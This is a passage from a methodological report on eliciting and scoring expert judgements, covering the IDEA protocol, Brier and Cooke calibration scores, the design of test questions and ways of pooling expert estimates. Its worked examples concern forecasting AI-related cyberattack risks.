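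The order of the questions matters less. Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest and highest values first so that people consider the extremes before they settle on a best guess. Mandel and colleagues tested the order alone in three online experiments with 550 Canadians and Americans. They asked a random half for the best estimate first and the other half for the range first. The order did not significantly affect the width of the ranges or their calibration. When converted to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value 62% to 67% of the time.

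Best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last, missing by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 22 when they didn't. Only one of nine separate comparisons was statistically significant. The participants were members of the public answering questions such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head, so experts might respond differently. Both halves of the participants gave a range and said how sure they were of it, so the experiments don't contradict the case for the fourth question.

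The experiments also showed that people easily make mistakes with the format. In the first two, only about three-quarters of the answer sets were complete and correctly ordered, with the best estimate between the lowest and the highest. In the third, 89% were. By then the researchers had added a reminder about the order to each page, but they had also moved the task to the start of the survey and screened participants more strictly, so the reminder may not account for all of the improvement.

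Neither format gives the analyst a full probability distribution. The experts don't say whether their best guess is an average, a midpoint or the most likely value, or how they would divide the remaining probability between the two ends. Much of the concern about AI risks is about rare and extreme losses, so the organisers need to ask about these separately, for example "What is the probability that more than 500 hospitals are affected?"

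### Converting the ranges

One expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 95% sure, so the analyst has to put the ranges on the same footing before anyone can compare them. Hemming and colleagues use a simple formula:

> New lower bound = best − (best − lowest) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence
>
> New upper bound = best + (highest − best) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

Suppose an expert estimates how many American hospitals will turn ambulances away because of cyberattacks next year. The expert's best guess is 40, and the expert is 60% sure that the number will be between 30 and 55. The panel uses 80% ranges, so each side of the range has to grow by a third (80/60 ≈ 1.33). The lowest value moves from 10 below the best guess to 13.3 below it, and the highest moves from 15 above it to 20 above it. The new range is about 26.7 to 60.

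If the expert had been 100% sure, the formula would have shrunk the range by a fifth. If the formula produces an impossible value, such as a negative number of hospitals, the analyst cuts the range off at zero. The experts see their converted ranges before the second round and can change any that look wrong.

The formula is an approximation. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the range would have to grow by about half to get from 60% to 80%, to roughly 25 to 63. The formula therefore makes people who state low confidence look more overconfident than they are. The effect is small for people who start close to the target. Participants in the experiments on question order were about 74% sure on average, so the formula widened a typical range by 8%, where a bell curve would have required 14%. This difference can explain only a little of the gap between their hit rates of 62% to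 67% and the target of 80%. Hemming and colleagues tried fitting curves to the answers and found that it made little difference to the charts or the discussions.

### What changes in the second round

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran the whole procedure by email and conference call in early 2016. They asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the commercial catch of coral trout, the number of days with water above 28°C and the volume of water flowing out of the Burdekin River. They assigned the participants at random to eight groups of nine or ten. Later that year, they could compare the predictions for 13 of the measurements with the true values. They could not check the fourteenth, which was about stranded turtles, because the people who count the turtles unexpectedly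 changed their methods during the study.

Before the discussion, the median group's 80% ranges contained 9 of the 13 true values. Afterwards they contained 10, compared with 10.4 under perfect calibration. The groups achieved this improvement without widening their ranges.

Hemming and colleagues measured the accuracy of best guesses on a scale from 0 (perfect) to about 0.3 (worst possible). In the first round, the median individual scored 0.042 and the median group average scored 0.032. After discussion, the median group scored 0.027. Averaging several people's answers therefore improved accuracy about twice as much as letting them talk and revise.

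People revised a median of 3 of their 13 best guesses and 7 of their 13 ranges. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 became less accurate. The typical person's changes were in the right direction about two-thirds of the time. When the group averages moved, they moved towards the truth only about half the time, so their better scores probably came from a few large corrections.

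Some of those corrections were very large. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, an observer would count during a two-minute tow along a certain reef. During the discussion, one participant changed an answer of 60 to 0.6, having apparently confused the starfish count with the percentage of coral cover. Hemming and colleagues' guide to the protocol shows a group in which one outlier raised the average to 10.16, although everyone else had answered 0.5 or less. After the discussion the average was 0.32, while the true value was 0.14. Marine scientists treat 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so even the corrected average would have wrongly indicated one.

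Misunderstandings like this happened even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity. Two of the 14 questions were ambiguous, and the facilitator had to clarify them between rounds.

Hanea and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American intelligence community's forecasting tournament. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered at least some of 155 questions about world events. Most became more accurate after the discussion. They also became more confident, giving narrower ranges. People who wrote more comments and shared or read more articles were considerably more accurate, but this may be because they were more motivated forecasters.

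The third test comes from repliCATS, a University of Melbourne project in which groups predict whether published research would replicate. A finding replicates if a second team repeats the study and again gets a statistically significant result in the same direction. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues gave 25 findings from social and behavioural science to five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Other teams had already tried to replicate all 25, so Wintle and colleagues could score the predictions immediately.

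They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 1, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the first round, individual scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, so the least accurate person did no better than someone who always answers 50%. After the discussion, scores improved by 0.03 on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), and 20 of the 25 people became more accurate.

Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the outcome, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. Those that improved moved by 13 percentage points on average, and those that got worse moved by 11. Across all 625, estimates ended up about 3 points closer to the outcome on average.

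All three tests show a modest improvement between the rounds, but they don't show that discussion caused it. None had a control group that answered twice without seeing or discussing other people's answers, and people can improve by thinking again on their own. Mandel and colleagues describe an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which some people gave a second estimate after imagining that their first was wrong. The average of their two estimates was more accurate than the average from people who simply estimated twice. The starfish example is better evidence for feedback, since someone who has misread a question may well misread it again when rethinking it alone, but it is only one example.

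### Shared mistakes

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. If ten experts make unrelated errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically about a third as large as one expert's. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all ten share, such as one from a mistaken report they all trust. Discussion can spread such errors among experts, which is the main argument against it and the reason that users of the Classical Model mostly avoid it.

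Discussion can therefore make the group's average less accurate even if it makes every expert more accurate. If discussion raised the correlation between any two of the ten experts' errors from 0.3 to 0.5, each expert's typical error would have to shrink by about 18% for the average to stay as accurate as before.

*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the loss of independence in the geopolitical forecasts was relatively modest and that the gain in group accuracy made up for it. In the reef estimates, people were more inclined to stick to their first answers than to follow the group.

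Hanea and colleagues warn that this might not hold where members of a group want status or have reasons to guard information. That could easily be true of a panel on AI risk, whose members may work for competing companies. Those who know most about a model's weaknesses may not be free to discuss them. Private second estimates protect people from pressure to conform, but they don't reveal information that someone has decided to withhold.

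### How accurate were the final answers?

When Wintle and colleagues averaged all the estimates for each finding, the average was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports successful replications of 151 out of 274 published claims, so predicting success every time would have been correct for about 55% of them. The 25 findings were a different set, but that rule would probably have scored well below 84% on them too.

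It is harder to say whether the IDEA procedure is responsible for the accuracy. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, note that earlier projects achieved accuracy of between 61% and 86% with surveys or prediction markets, where people bet on the results. The 86% came from a project on 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, where a simple survey without discussion did as well as the market. Because the projects used different findings, these percentages don't show which method is best.

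Fraser and colleagues also warn that some participants may have known the results, which were already public. The researchers had removed ten findings that had been in the news, and facilitators asked anyone who was confident of knowing an outcome to stay out of that discussion. The participants were mostly psychologists judging psychology, which is close to an ideal case. Wintle and colleagues report that experts in another project predicted the results of five replications in cancer biology, and that 73% of their forecasts were for success, but all five replications failed.

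In a later, larger test, Mody and 33 co-authors studied predictions from repliCATS and a prediction market and found that people were reasonably accurate with either method, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues averaged the answers of all 58 people who completed both rounds. This large group did about as well as a typical group of five to nine. A bigger panel is mainly useful in case people drop out.

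The researchers also could not have picked the best people in advance. Experience and colleagues' recommendations were again poor predictors of performance, as was self-rated knowledge. The clearest difference was between men and women. The median woman's 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the median man, although women's ranges were also somewhat wider. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts.

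### How much time to allow

The reef study and the replication study put the same procedure on very different timetables.

| | Reef study, by email | Replication study, in person |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Two weeks for all questions | About 15 minutes per finding |
| Discussion | Ten days of comments | About 15 minutes per finding |
| Second estimates | Five days | Straight after the discussion |
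| Whole exercise | Five weeks | Two days |
| People who left between rounds | 18 of 76 | None |
| Best estimates changed | Median of 3 out of 13 per person | 375 of 625 |

People changed their minds far more often in the workshop than in the reef study. One possible reason is that comments are easier to ignore by email than in person, and the reef participants sent theirs to the facilitator, who passed them on once a day. However, the reef participants were estimating quantities and the workshop participants probabilities, so the difference may have nothing to do with the format. In both studies, about two-thirds of the changes were in the right direction.

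Email is cheap and lets people take part from anywhere, but its main drawback is that participants drop out. In the reef study, 101 people signed consent forms, 76 answered the first round and 58 finished. Most of those who left between the rounds said they had too much other work. Hemming and colleagues found that keeping these people's first-round answers in the group averages made the averages slightly worse. The people who left had been as accurate as everyone else in the first round, but they hadn't gone on to correct their mistakes.

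Remote work also makes very large projects possible. Between 2019 and 2020, 550 people assessed 3,000 research findings for repliCATS, about a third of them in workshops and the rest remotely. Participants in distant time zones couldn't talk live, so they exchanged comments over several days. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that this left less room for discussion.

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking experts no more than 15 to 20 questions a day in person, to avoid tiring them. The replication workshop stayed below this limit, with 25 findings in two days, but at half an hour each these still took more than 12 hours. Fraser and colleagues say that the quality of answers is thought to decline as a session goes on, but they didn't measure how fast. Participants in the workshop gave written reasons for 84% of their first estimates and 60% of their second ones, perhaps because they were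 getting tired or had nothing to add.

None of these studies shows how much time is enough, because none randomly assigned panels to different amounts of time per question, such as 10 or 30 minutes, and compared their accuracy. All five groups in the replication study had roughly the same schedule, and a two-week deadline is a poor guide to how many hours people worked. Comparing fast and slow experts within a panel wouldn't answer the question either. Hard questions take longer, so extra time could appear to make people less accurate.

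Organisers therefore have to choose a time limit without much evidence. Fifteen minutes was enough for a psychologist to read a summary of a psychology experiment and look through the paper, but it is unlikely to be enough for someone who must understand a long safety evaluation of an AI model before estimating what the results mean for the risk of an attack. A panel with 12 hours can answer 24 questions at half an hour each or 12 at an hour each, and the shorter list is probably better for unfamiliar and complicated material.

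A mixed format can also save time. The experts read the material and send in their first estimates from home, over a week or two, and then meet to discuss them. Hemming and colleagues recommend a workshop between the rounds where this is practical. The facilitator can spend most of the meeting on the questions where the first answers were furthest apart. But the panel may hurry past a question that everyone has misread in the same way.

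## Scoring judgements against known answers

To score test questions about events, analysts compare the expert's probabilities with what happened. For questions about quantities, they count how many true values fell in each part of the expert's ranges. Most panels answer so few test questions that only large differences between experts show up.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 as a check on weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

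Suppose an expert gives 80% to each of 20 events, and 12 of them happen. Each of those 12 adds 0.2² = 0.04, and each of the other 8 adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 5.6, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.28. The expert would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

Miscalibration accounts for 0.04 of the 0.28, which is the square of the gap between the 80% the expert stated and the 60% of events that happened. The remaining 0.24 is what the expert would have scored by saying 60% for every event, so better calibration alone could not have removed it.

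In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that any Brier score splits up in a similar way:

> Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It equals *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the fraction that happened, and is largest when half of them happened.

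*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this decomposition by grouping events according to the probability the expert gave them. If a fraction *q* of the events given probability *p* happened, their average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The average of the first term over all the groups is the reliability. The average of the second is *y*(1 − *y*) minus the resolution, which is the average squared distance between each group's *q* and the overall *y*. The example with 20 events has only one group, so its resolution is zero.

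The forecasts Ann, Ben and Carol made about whether each of 100 software releases was flawed show how the parts combine. Ann gave every release a 30% chance of being flawed. Ben was calibrated and separated the flawed releases from the sound ones well. Carol was certain about every release.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
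| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Carol | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Someone who gives every event the overall frequency, as Ann did, gets a score equal to the uncertainty term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats that score as the benchmark for a useful forecast, which must have more resolution than miscalibration, as Carol's narrowly does.

Carol also beats Ann, although Ann is perfectly calibrated. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, objects to scores of this kind for that reason. In one of Cooke's examples, two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days and use each probability equally often. The perfectly calibrated expert gets a worse score than the other, whose probabilities are wildly off. In another example, an expert gives heads a 50% probability on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert's Brier score is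 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the probabilities were badly wrong.

Splitting up the score answers part of this objection. With 50 heads, the whole 0.25 is uncertainty, and with 100 heads it is all miscalibration. An analyst with enough of Carol's past forecasts could also correct her by reading her "certainly flawed" as 67% and her "certainly sound" as 14%, which would lower her score to about 0.15. This would not help Ann, who gave every release the same number. But a decision-maker who uses a panel's probabilities without correcting them needs them to be calibrated already, and a single average score can hide miscalibration.

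Resolution alone can also mislead because, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, it ignores direction. Someone who gave 0% to everything that happened and 100% to everything that didn't would have the highest possible resolution but a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, they expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90%, they expect 0.25, and if they say 100%, they expect 0.30. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* expects (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

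Squaring the differences gives experts a reason to report what they believe. If the analyst averaged the absolute differences instead, an expert who is 70% sure would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. Lower scores are better, so the expert would do best to exaggerate.

Prizes can give forecasters a reason not to report their true probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction contest in the mathematics department at the University of York. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along. People who are behind have the opposite incentive, since only a bold forecast can win them the prize. MacKay recommends collecting all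 the forecasts in advance and making any bonus proportional to the score, with no threshold to reach.

People who can choose their questions can improve their average score by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A true 50% question would score 0.25 and worsen their average. Comparing people who answered different questions is also unfair, because their scores depend on how uncertain the questions were. Someone who forecasts rain by quoting the local frequency scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten.

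All the experts should therefore answer the same test questions. If a few answers are missing, the analyst can estimate them. In a University of Melbourne thesis, *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments*, Dharmarathne (2020) deleted 10% and then 25% of the forecasts six people had made on 31 questions. Filling the gaps with repeated estimates that allowed for each question's difficulty gave Brier scores closer to the originals than ignoring the gaps did.

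Even when forecasters answer identical questions, luck strongly affects their scores. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% every time, and another says 80%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score about 24% of the time. With 100 events, this still happens about 11% of the time.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve shows at which probabilities a forecaster's judgements are too high or too low. The analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots how often the events in each group happened against the stated probability. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. For an overconfident forecaster, events given 90% might happen 75% of the time and events given 10% might happen 25% of the time, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal.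 If a forecaster overestimates every risk, the whole curve lies below the diagonal.

Each point on a calibration curve needs many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to ten events, five to nine of them could easily happen, so a point at 50% or 90% is very weak evidence of miscalibration. With 20 test questions spread over ten groups, most of the curve is noise. Wider groups help, but then a single point mixes forecasts of, say, 62% and 78%, and the split into reliability and resolution is only approximate.

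### Scoring ranges

The simplest measure for ranges is the hit rate, the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value. It doesn't show whether the misses were too high or too low, or how accurate the medians were. An expert whose medians were all too high could still have a perfect hit rate.

Cooke's statistical accuracy uses more of what the expert said. In the Classical Model, an expert's 5% value, median and 95% value divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst finds the share of true answers in each bin, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and calculates:

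> Statistic = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

*N* is the number of questions, and an empty bin adds nothing. The part in square brackets is the relative entropy of the observed shares to the expected ones, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are unrelated, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth). Statistical accuracy is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large from that distribution.

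Suppose Dan and Eve each answer ten test questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Statistic** | | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| **Statistical accuracy** | | 0.014 | 0.55 |

For Dan, the bracket is 0.538 − 0.122 − 0.162 + 0.277 = 0.531, and multiplying by 20 gives 10.6. Half of the true answers fell outside Dan's 90% intervals, and a calibrated expert would do this badly only about 1.4% of the time. Eve's intervals contained all ten answers.

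Eve could not have scored 1, because that would require half an answer in each outer bin. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that the best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. They imagine another expert who gives the same ranges as someone with that score, but whose medians are exactly right on four questions. An answer equal to the median counts as below it, so this expert's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and their score falls to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are all well above 0.05.

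### Informativeness

The Classical Model measures informativeness with a separate information score. The analyst first sets the span of plausible answers for each question. This is the shortest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer (if the analyst knows it), extended by 10% at each end. For percentages, the span can be 0 to 100.

The score measures how far the expert's distribution is from one that spreads the probability evenly over this span. For each bin, the analyst divides the probability the expert gave it (0.05 or 0.45) by the share of the span that the bin covers, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies the result by the expert's probability. The analyst adds the results for the four bins to get the score for that question, then averages the scores over the questions.

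On a scale of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. In another of Hanea and Nane's examples, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, even though that range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because putting 45% of the probability between 15 and 17 is a very specific claim.

When the answers span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of deaths from a catastrophe might, the analyst normally measures the span on a logarithmic scale. A person's information score also depends on the rest of the panel, because one extreme answer stretches the span and makes everybody else look more informative, so information scores from different panels aren't comparable.

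According to Cooke, experts' information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while their statistical accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get an expert's weight, so differences in weight come mostly from statistical accuracy.

### How little ten questions reveal

The usual number of test questions has long been ten. If an analyst trusts every expert whose 90% intervals contain at least eight of the ten answers, a calibrated expert will fail about 7% of the time. An overconfident expert whose "90%" intervals really contain the truth 70% of the time will pass about 38% of the time.

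Statistical accuracy has the same weakness. Dharmarathne simulated an expert like this, whose misses fell equally often on each side, and counted how often the score dropped below 0.05. The first row of this table is a direct calculation for the same expert, and the other rows are Dharmarathne's results.

| Test questions | Chance of detecting the overconfident expert |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 25 | 61% |
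| 30 | 70% |
| 50 | 90% |

A less extreme expert, whose intervals held 75% of the answers and whose misses fell more often on the low side, had only a 43% chance of being detected with 25 questions. Raising that chance to 90% took about 80 questions. When the first expert escaped detection with 25 questions by scoring above 0.05, their average score was 0.26, so a panel that weighted people by their scores could give this expert a large weight.

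Dharmarathne argues that the test puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a score above 0.05 means only that the analyst lacks strong evidence of miscalibration. An equivalence test instead assumes that the expert is miscalibrated until the data show otherwise. For 90% intervals, Dharmarathne counted an expert as calibrated if the intervals would contain the truth between 85% and 95% of the time in the long run.

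This test is safer but needs far more data than any panel can supply. With 100 intervals, an expert is certain to pass only with exactly 91 hits, and a random draw decides the result for 90 or 92. Even with 250 intervals, a perfectly calibrated expert would fail about a third of the time. In the simulations, a similar test for Cooke's four bins hardly ever passed the miscalibrated experts, but Dharmarathne did not measure how many good experts it would fail.

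Cooke accepts that ten questions allow only coarse distinctions, and defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden the experts. On this view, the aim is to measure how well the data support each expert, and differences between experts on real panels are usually large. The huge gap between the best and worst experts on the Great Lakes panel fits this defence. Ten questions are enough to tell two such experts apart, but not to establish that the better one is calibrated.

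Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions if there are no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. They say this figure comes from experience, not from studies of how quickly experts tire. In *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014), Eggstaff and colleagues examined how the number of test questions affects Cooke's method. They used cross-validation, in which the analyst works out the weights from some of the test questions and checks them on the rest. Their results supported the method but suggested that its performance may no longer be assured above a certain number of test questions.

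Scoring event probabilities takes even more questions than scoring ranges, because a yes or no carries less information than a number. In *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, Hanea and Nane (2019) divided the probability scale into ten equal bins and calculated a version of Cooke's score for events. They cite a rule of thumb that each bin should have at least four expected events and four expected non-events. Under this rule, a bin centred on 5% needs 80 questions, and the ten bins together need 288.

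One study tested two versions of Cooke's score and a new score on 84 people from the American intelligence community's forecasting tournament, each of whom had answered at least ten questions. With fewer than 25 questions, the results were often hard to interpret. Even among people with more than 20 answers, two of the scores sometimes differed by more than 0.7 for the same person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new score has an exact distribution for small samples, but it compares only the total number of events that happened with the total expected, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Someone who gave 5% to ten events that all happened and 95% to ten that didn't would get a very high score.

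### Questions that share a surprise

More questions help much less if the answers are related. Suppose a panel's 30 test questions are all about AI models' scores on different benchmarks next quarter, and a company then releases an unexpectedly strong model. Most of the answers will be above the experts' medians and many will be above their 95% values, so every expert will look badly calibrated because of one surprise.

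Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering questions with different levels of dependence. When the questions were unrelated, between 3% and 6% of the experts scored below 0.05, depending on the number of questions. At one fairly strong level of dependence, 10% did so with 10 questions, 26% with 30 and 62% with 100. Adding related questions strengthened the false evidence that the experts were poorly calibrated. In the most extreme case, 100 questions provided only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

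Calleo also estimated the dependence in three published studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and economic growth. Their 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Calleo's corrected scores removed most of the false rejections in the simulations. But if all the answers come out higher than an expert expected, the expert may be biased, or one surprise may have raised them all, and a single set of answers can't fully separate these explanations. Analysts can reduce the problem beforehand by choosing questions whose answers have different causes, for example some about benchmark scores, some about reported incidents and some about safety test results.

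### Choosing test questions

The best test questions cover the same subject as the target questions, and their answers come out soon after the experts have responded. Hanea and Nane give the example of a panel that meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of children in Europe who will be unvaccinated in 2030. The test questions ask for the shares from 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish in December 2019. Nobody on the panel can look up these figures, and estimating them takes much the same knowledge as estimating the 2030 share.

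If no such report is due, the analyst can use existing answers that the experts don't know, perhaps from confidential records, or questions from a related subject. The table applies Hanea and Nane's ranking to a panel estimating how many American hospitals will turn ambulances away in 2027 because of attacks by AI agents.

| | Answer comes out later | Answer exists but the experts don't know it |
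|---|---|---|
| **Same subject** | Hospitals that turn ambulances away because of cyberattacks next quarter (best) | The same figure for last quarter, from unpublished records (reasonable) |
| **Neighbouring subject** | School districts that close because of cyberattacks next quarter (reasonable) | The same figure for last quarter (last resort) |

Sometimes the questions with known answers can only come from a neighbouring subject. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species in which it was new. No data on that pair existed, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

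The test questions should also match the target questions in format. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which the experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. A panel that will give probabilities of events should therefore practise and be scored on that kind of question. If the target questions need knowledge of both biology and AI, the test questions should cover both, or the analyst should consider separate panels. Nobody knows how well experts' skill in one field carries over to the other.

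A good test question also has to be one that skill helps to answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) rules out questions such as the roll of a fair die or whether a share price will pass a certain level on a certain day, because better research hardly improves the answer. Questions that experts can answer from memory are also unsuitable, because they don't test how well experts judge what they don't know.

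The analyst needs a specialist or two to help write the test questions, and those people can't then join the panel. The background material must not contain the answers. If the answers already exist and the experts work from home, a facilitator should be on the call while they respond, so that nobody looks the answers up. Mixing the test questions with the target questions makes the test questions harder to spot and keeps the experts from answering all of one set when they are tired.

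### Questions that nobody can score

Many of the most important questions about AI risk will never produce a useful score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Expert groups also disagree with one another on these topics, so human judgements are an uncertain baseline.

Scoring is hardest for very rare events. Suppose one expert gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters and another gives 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 90% if the second expert is right and 37% if the first is. A thousand resolved questions with no disasters would therefore favour the second expert by a factor of only about 2.5.

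The Brier score is particularly insensitive to errors about very unlikely events. An expert who says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 scores only about 0.0001 worse per question, on average, than one who gives the true chance. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, the penalty for this mistake is about a hundred times as large. An expert who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

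MacKay describes another proper score, designed for earthquake forecasters. The forecaster gives up a share of their pay equal to the stated probability and, if an earthquake comes, pays a penalty that is larger the lower the forecast was. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs almost a tenth of the usual pay, but cuts the penalty from 13.8 to 2.3 times that pay. Rules like these give people a reason to be honest about small probabilities, but if no earthquake comes, the analyst can't use them to tell who was right.

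Judgements about distant events cannot be scored until it is too late to use the scores. A panel that estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, for example, needs to know now whose judgement to trust.

A conditional question can't be scored if its condition never holds. Suppose a panel estimates the chance of an attack if a developer adds a safeguard and the chance if it doesn't. The developer will do only one of these, so at least one of the estimates can't be scored. Scoring only the conditionals that resolve can also mislead. Developers may be more likely to add safeguards after seeing warning signs, so attacks could be more common where safeguards exist, even if the safeguards work.

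Analysts can replace some of these questions with ones whose answers will become known. For example, they can ask about the next year instead of the next ten, but this helps only if the event is fairly common. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance per year and another gives it 5%, a year without one favours the first expert by a factor of only 1.04, and ten such years by about 1.5.

Milder versions of the event give more data. Attacks that disrupt a single hospital are more frequent than attacks that disrupt five, and an analyst can score a panel on them within months. The analyst then has to assume that people who judge small attacks well also judge large ones well, although large attacks might require different skills and involve different attackers.

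Pooling many unlikely events also works, but only if they aren't too rare. If an expert gives a 1% probability to each of 200 unrelated events, about two should happen, and six or more would be strong evidence that the expert's probabilities are too low. For events at 1 in 10,000, the same check would take about 20,000 questions.

Another approach is to look for indirect signs of a good forecaster. In the pilot study for *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), 170 people took a range of cognitive tests and each answered 15 forecasting questions, so researchers could see which test scores correlated with accuracy. Tests like these might help to choose a panel when no suitable questions will resolve in time, but they can't show whether an expert who says 5% should have said 1%.

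Near-term questions about the same subject remain the most direct substitute. However, an expert may predict next quarter's cyberattacks on hospitals well by extending the recent trend, while the question for 2027 is whether AI agents will break that trend.

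## Combining the experts: equal weights, earned weights or agreement

A panel of ten experts gives ten answers to each question, but the person making the decision usually needs one. The analyst can average the answers with equal weights, give more weight to the experts who did well on test questions, or ask the group to agree on an answer. Hanea and colleagues say some disagreement remains about how best to combine the answers.

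### Averaging percentiles and averaging distributions

Averaging experts' probabilities for an event is simple. If one expert says 10% and another says 30%, the average is 20%. When experts estimate a quantity, each gives a distribution, and the two common ways of averaging distributions can give very different results.

On their ten test questions, Dan's 90% ranges missed five true answers and Eve's missed none. Both now estimate how many American hospitals will turn ambulances away next year because of cyberattacks.

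| | 5% value | Median | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Eve | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Average of their percentiles | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| Average of their distributions | 11 | 36 | 78 |

To average the percentiles, the analyst takes the midpoint of the two 5% values, of the two medians and of the two 95% values. This is called quantile averaging, and IDEA panels commonly use it.

To average the distributions, which is called linear pooling, the analyst averages probabilities instead. Dan gives a 95% chance that the number will be 30 or lower, and Eve gives about 4%, so the pool gives 49%. Repeating this for every possible number produces a full distribution, from which the analyst reads off the percentiles. (Dan and Eve stated only three values each. The calculation spreads their probability evenly between those values and a little way beyond the extremes, as the Classical Model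 does.)

Quantile averaging hides disagreement. Dan's range is 20 hospitals wide and Eve's is 40, so the average is 30 wide, and it would still be 30 wide if Eve had said 440 to 480. The analyst would report 25 to 55 as a 90% range, but Dan and Eve on average give only a 30% chance that the number falls within it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 average to 5 to 6, which overlaps with neither.

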